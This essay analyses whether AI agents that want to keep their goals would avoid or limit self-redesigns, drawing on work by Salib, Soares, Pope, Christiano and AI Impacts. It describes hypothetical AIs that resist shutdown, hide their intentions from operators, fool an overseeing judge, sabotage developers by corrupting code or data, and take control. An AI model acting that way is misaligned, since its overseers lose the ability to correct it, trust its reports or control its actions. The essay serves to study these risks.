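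## Must an agent that wants to keep its goals avoid large redesigns?

An agent that cannot be sure its goal will survive a redesign could decline to make one. Whether that is sensible depends on why it wants to keep the goal. Omohundro argues that keeping a goal is a means of achieving it, because a successor without the goal is unlikely to achieve it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also includes goal preservation among the subgoals that help with almost any final goal, but it includes greater intelligence too, and a redesign may increase intelligence but fail to preserve the goal.

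Suppose an agent will achieve an amount 1 of what it wants if it stays as it is. A redesign would multiply this by g, but with probability p it would corrupt the goal, and the successor would then achieve nothing that the original agent values. The redesign is worth making if:

(1 − p) × g > 1

If the redesign doubles what the agent can achieve, the agent should accept a risk of up to 50% that its goals will be corrupted. For a tenfold gain it should accept up to 90%, and for a 10% gain only about 9%. These limits are lower if a corrupted successor would do harm by the standard of the original goals. If that harm would be as large as what the agent achieves now, the limits fall to 33% for a doubling and 82% for a tenfold gain.

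An agent that already achieves 95% of everything it could want should refuse any redesign with more than a 5% chance of losing all of it, however capable the successor would be. An agent whose goal has no upper limit may have reason to take a larger risk. Either agent might do better to wait if the delay makes the redesign safer. For example, if waiting loses 1% of the goal's value but halves the risk from 20% to 10%, the redesign's expected value rises from 80% to about 89% of what an immediate, successful redesign would achieve.

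### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

Salib expects most AIs that could improve themselves to wait. People fear highly capable AI because great ability can go with any goal, almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, and nobody knows how to give it the right goal reliably. An AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable successor. Salib imagines a paper-clip AI that builds a stronger system to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, and by the time the maker tries to switch it off, it has learned to protect itself. Salib thinks an AI that rewrites its own code runs the same risk, and that it has no reason to become a system that would pursue something else.

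In his account, the outcome depends on the order in which an AI becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align an improved version with its own goals. He expects recognition to come first, because the AI needs only to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones, while improving itself also takes expertise in machine learning. Alignment should come last, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that shares a particular goal. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability until someone solves alignment, "at least if AIs have their way".

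If alignment were easier than self-improvement, AIs would have no reason to pause. But Salib points out that people can already improve AI, so if alignment were easier, people should be close to solving it.

The order he predicted looks plausible so far. Language models can explain the danger and now do much of the work in some AI research, but nobody can guarantee that a trained successor will have its maker's goals. AI progress has not levelled off, but this hardly tests the prediction, because people still decide whether to build the next model.

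A few exceptions could undo the effect of widespread caution. If ten AIs could improve themselves and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten would refuse would be about 35%. Those that went ahead might not care about keeping their goals, or might have goals simple enough to copy reliably. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib adds that a successor whose goals had drifted would want to keep the new ones, so it would not restore the old ones.

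The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes nearly the opposite view. Its page *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like. It suggests that an AI produced by today's training methods might work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that could understand itself.

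Such a redesign could make the goal easier to preserve later. Suppose each of 100 small changes to an opaque system carries a 1% risk of corrupting its goal, for a total risk of about 63%. If the agent first moves to a comprehensible design at a risk of 20%, and each of the 100 changes then carries a risk of 0.1%, the total is about 28%. An agent that wants to keep its goal and expects to improve itself many times could therefore have a reason to make one large redesign early.

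### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI will at some point become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will not extend to them. He calls this a sharp left turn. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more descendants, partly by giving them appetites for food and sex. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept these appetites but did not make reproduction their overriding aim, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

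Soares argues that a system learns the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so training tends to push it towards general competence. Training doesn't push it towards one particular goal in the same way, he says, because competence is useful for nearly any goal. He imagines developers who train an AI in games to follow instructions and to let certain characters remove it from play. The AI also learns to answer moral questions well, and the developers conclude that alignment is easy. When its abilities later extend to the real world, it stops accepting shutdown, because being shut down would interfere with almost anything it might want.

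If Soares is right, an agent could keep its architecture and still lose much of what its training had instilled. He treats self-improvement as only one possible route to large gains in ability, and notes that humans overtook other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains. Trained habits that conflict with the agent's other aims seem most at risk. A goal that the agent already uses to choose its plans is better protected, because the agent has a reason to preserve it as its abilities grow.

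Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy between human evolution and AI training. Evolution passed on very little of what an animal learned during its life, so each generation started almost from scratch. Human culture removed much of that bottleneck, so knowledge could build up far faster than genes changed. AI training stores what a network learns directly in its weights, so Pope sees no similar bottleneck whose removal would cause a sudden jump.

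*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a historical case can still be evidence after someone has explained it. It argues that Pope's standard would require people to give up most arguments from precedent. The objection is fair, but Pope's explanation still weakens this precedent if AI training lacks the cause of the human jump.

A comment under Soares's essay points out that evolution selected whole patterns of behavior, while some AI systems learn a world model and a reward function separately and plan with both. Such a system can improve its predictions without changing its reward function. This should help a goal survive, though a new ontology could still leave the reward function with nothing to refer to.

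The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also considers the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently an AI works and how much people supervise it. People can correct a supervised system as it meets new situations. An agent that redesigns itself without outside review is closer to the case that worries Soares.

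### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an extremely intelligent one and will already have transformed the world. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

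Christiano does not think we can learn much about AI from the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution did not select animals for usefulness, so usefulness could jump as a side effect of other changes. AI developers aim for usefulness directly, so it should improve more smoothly.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that an invention can be technically similar to earlier ones even if none of them had a similar effect. AlphaGo relied mostly on existing techniques but broke the trend in computer Go. Humans differ from chimpanzees by relatively few genes but can build nuclear plants, which evolution never trained them to do. Yudkowsky takes these examples as evidence that a small change of design can produce a large and very general gain. If he is right, limiting the size of each edit would not limit how much more capable the next version became.

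He also describes an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. The AI behaves well because it knows they would catch it otherwise. A slightly better version that can hide everything may misbehave at once. A gate that extrapolated from the weaker version's good behavior would give no warning.

Christiano's claim is about performance, so the slightly worse predecessor could have a very different design. In 2018, for example, the best recurrent translation network and the larger Transformer scored nearly the same. Smooth progress can therefore include large redesigns, but it would make them easier to supervise, because the old version would not be far less capable than the new one.

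### How often has technology jumped?

The research group AI Impacts looked for historical evidence on this disagreement in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), which measures how many years ahead of the previous trend a new record arrived. Suppose a technology improves by two units a year and its last record, set five years ago, was 600. A new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in five, which AI Impacts counts as a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers called a discontinuity substantial if it was at least ten years, large if it was at least 100, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

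They examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial discontinuities from 63 events. Only ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. Such discontinuities occurred in 32% of the trends and accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) says its researchers deliberately looked for discontinuous cases. *A prior for technological discontinuities* instead considered 50 technologies, found 12 with apparently big discontinuities, and guessed that about four, or 8%, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. It adds that even 8% may be too high.

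The result can also depend heavily on which curve researchers extend. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fitted the earlier growth better.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend was very short. Ten years is a high threshold for modern AI. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a jump would have to add 140 points to meet it. The gain from o1-mini to the full o1 was about six.

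The survey has a more basic limitation for an agent considering a redesign, because it measured jumps in performance, not changes of design. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) leaves open how often a "new kind of thing" causes a discontinuity. One of its examples shows why this is hard to judge. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, close to the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. It could not cross the Atlantic, so it did not affect the speed record for the crossing. Aircraft gradually gained speed and range, and in 1919 one crossed nonstop at about four times the liners' record speed.

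The record for the crossing jumped only after aircraft had been improving for 16 years. An agent could similarly develop a new design alongside the old one and switch only when the new one was ready. Improving the new design in small steps would give a checker time to learn how it worked, but would not let the checker compare it part by part with the old one.

Grace also found that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She considers this a quick observation that needs checking. If the same holds for self-improving systems, a successful redesign may start a period of rapid change just when the agent has the least experience with its new design.

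### Refusing redesigns or limiting their size

An agent that refuses every redesign assumes that its present design is good enough and that its goal is safe as long as the design stays the same. Ordinary learning can put the goal at risk by changing the agent's ontology, so the agent might have to limit what it learns as well. It also needs its owners to keep running it, and Salib notes that people are likely to stop spending resources on an old model once they develop a better one.

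The agent could still make copies of itself or run on faster hardware. Salib considers hardware improvement relatively low-risk, partly because it might require a semiconductor factory, which would give people a good chance to notice and intervene. Even copies with the same goal may produce results that none of them wants, just as corporations and governments often act in ways that differ from their members' goals.

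Accepting only small steps allows more improvement, but it assumes that useful small steps exist, that the gate's errors don't build up too much, and that small edits have small effects. The last assumption would fail if Yudkowsky is right that small changes produced the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans. To reduce this danger, the agent could stop for a fuller check whenever a small edit produced an unexpectedly large gain, including on unrelated tasks.

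Slower progress may be worth accepting in return for lower risk. If small steps would increase the agent's achievement by 60% with a total risk of 5%, their expected value is 1.6 × 0.95 = 1.52. A redesign that doubled its achievement with a 30% risk would have an expected value of 2 × 0.70 = 1.40. The redesign would have to multiply the achievement by about 2.2 to be the better choice. But the agent might have a deadline that leaves no time for small steps, or be at a local optimum where no small step would help.

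### Specifying the goal afresh

An agent could redesign itself freely and then restate its goal in the new system's terms. This avoids a long series of translations in which small errors build up. It works best for a goal with a source outside the agent, such as its users' wishes.

The policy assumes that the agent knows its goal and can make the new system adopt it. Both may be easy if the goal is an explicit formula whose terms still exist in the new ontology. But Salib sees no way for an AI to read a goal it learned in training without first solving much the same interpretability problem that people face.

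If the new system has to learn its goal through training, it could learn the wrong one even when the goal is stated correctly. Salib gives three reasons to expect this. First, many other goals earn the same rewards in training, and a system that happens to pursue one of them early may keep building on it. Second, abstract goals are hard to plan with. People find it much easier to plan their morning around food than around their number of descendants. Third, developers discard systems that visibly tamper with their reward, which may remove some of the systems that pursue the formal objective most directly.

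An agent could reduce the risk by training the new world model before giving it anything to pursue, then finding the relevant concepts in the finished model and connecting them to a planner. This assumes that the model contains those concepts and that the agent can find them. The agent would also need to test the result in unfamiliar situations, because Soares's imagined developers got good results from every test they ran before the sharp left turn.

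### Keeping the old version as judge

Under the remaining policy, the old version keeps running and decides whether the new one may act. The original goal then still exists if the redesign goes wrong, but the old version has to recognise the failure and be able to reverse it.

The new version could defeat the judge by predicting which answers it would approve, by hiding its plans or by taking control, as the steel collector did. If the new version has a different goal, it has no reason to help undo the redesign. The old version would therefore need to control something the new one cannot change, such as the hardware they both run on.

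The policy also limits the gain from the redesign. If the judge must understand every decision, the new version can do little that the old one could not understand. The judge can allow more where results are easier to check than to produce, as with a mathematical proof, and less where a plan's effects will appear only after ten years, because by then it may be too late to reverse them.

A smaller difference in ability should make the judge more reliable. If Christiano is right, the difference may often be small. The agent can also try to keep it small by converting its trained network to the new architecture before training it further. But after several redesigns, the original judge may be much less capable than the newest version. If a later version takes over as judge, the agent again depends on each version to pass the right goal to the next.

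### Does competition force large redesigns?

An agent might prefer to delay a large redesign but fear that a less cautious rival will overtake it. This fear justifies the redesign only if some rival will accept more risk and the redesign gives an advantage that small steps would not.

Salib notes that AI development may resemble a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player needs to trust the others. Suppose two agents each achieve 1 if neither redesigns itself, and a redesign has a 30% chance of corrupting an agent's goal. If only one agent redesigns itself and keeps its goal, it achieves 1.3 and the other gets 0.2. If both redesign themselves, neither gains an advantage, and each achieves 0.7 on average.

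An agent that is sure its rival will wait should also wait, because redesigning itself has an expected value of only 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, compared with 1 for waiting. If it is sure the rival will go ahead, it should redesign itself too, since that is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth only 0.2. Even a 16% chance that the rival will go ahead is enough to make redesigning the better choice. If a successful redesign were worth 1.6 instead of 1.3, the expected value would rise to 1.12, and each agent would go ahead even if it were sure the other would wait.

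Salib thinks AIs might cooperate more easily than people. They could show one another their code, or predict the choices of exact copies of themselves, and at first there may be very few of them. But showing code helps only if the other agents can understand it, and neural networks are difficult to understand. He also suggests that AIs might try to stop people from building better models, for example by adding bugs to the code or corrupting the data. AIs that try to protect their goals could therefore be dangerous to their developers.

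The advantage of a redesign depends on how long a cautious competitor would take to catch up. Estimates of the Transformer's gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM range from about 7× to 352×. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, a developer who kept the LSTM would need about 1.4 to 4 years to catch up, or longer if the Transformer's advantage grew in the meantime. In image recognition, by contrast, researchers closed the gap by adding features of the new design to the old one. A delay of a year or two might matter little in the gradual world Christiano describes, but it could be decisive if one system can suddenly gain control over the others.

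Developers may also override an AI's caution. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* expects an AI to be able to take over the world before it can build a stronger AI that perfectly shares its values. The commenter says this fits a scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but isn't reassured, because they expect developers to make AIs improve themselves once AIs are capable of it.
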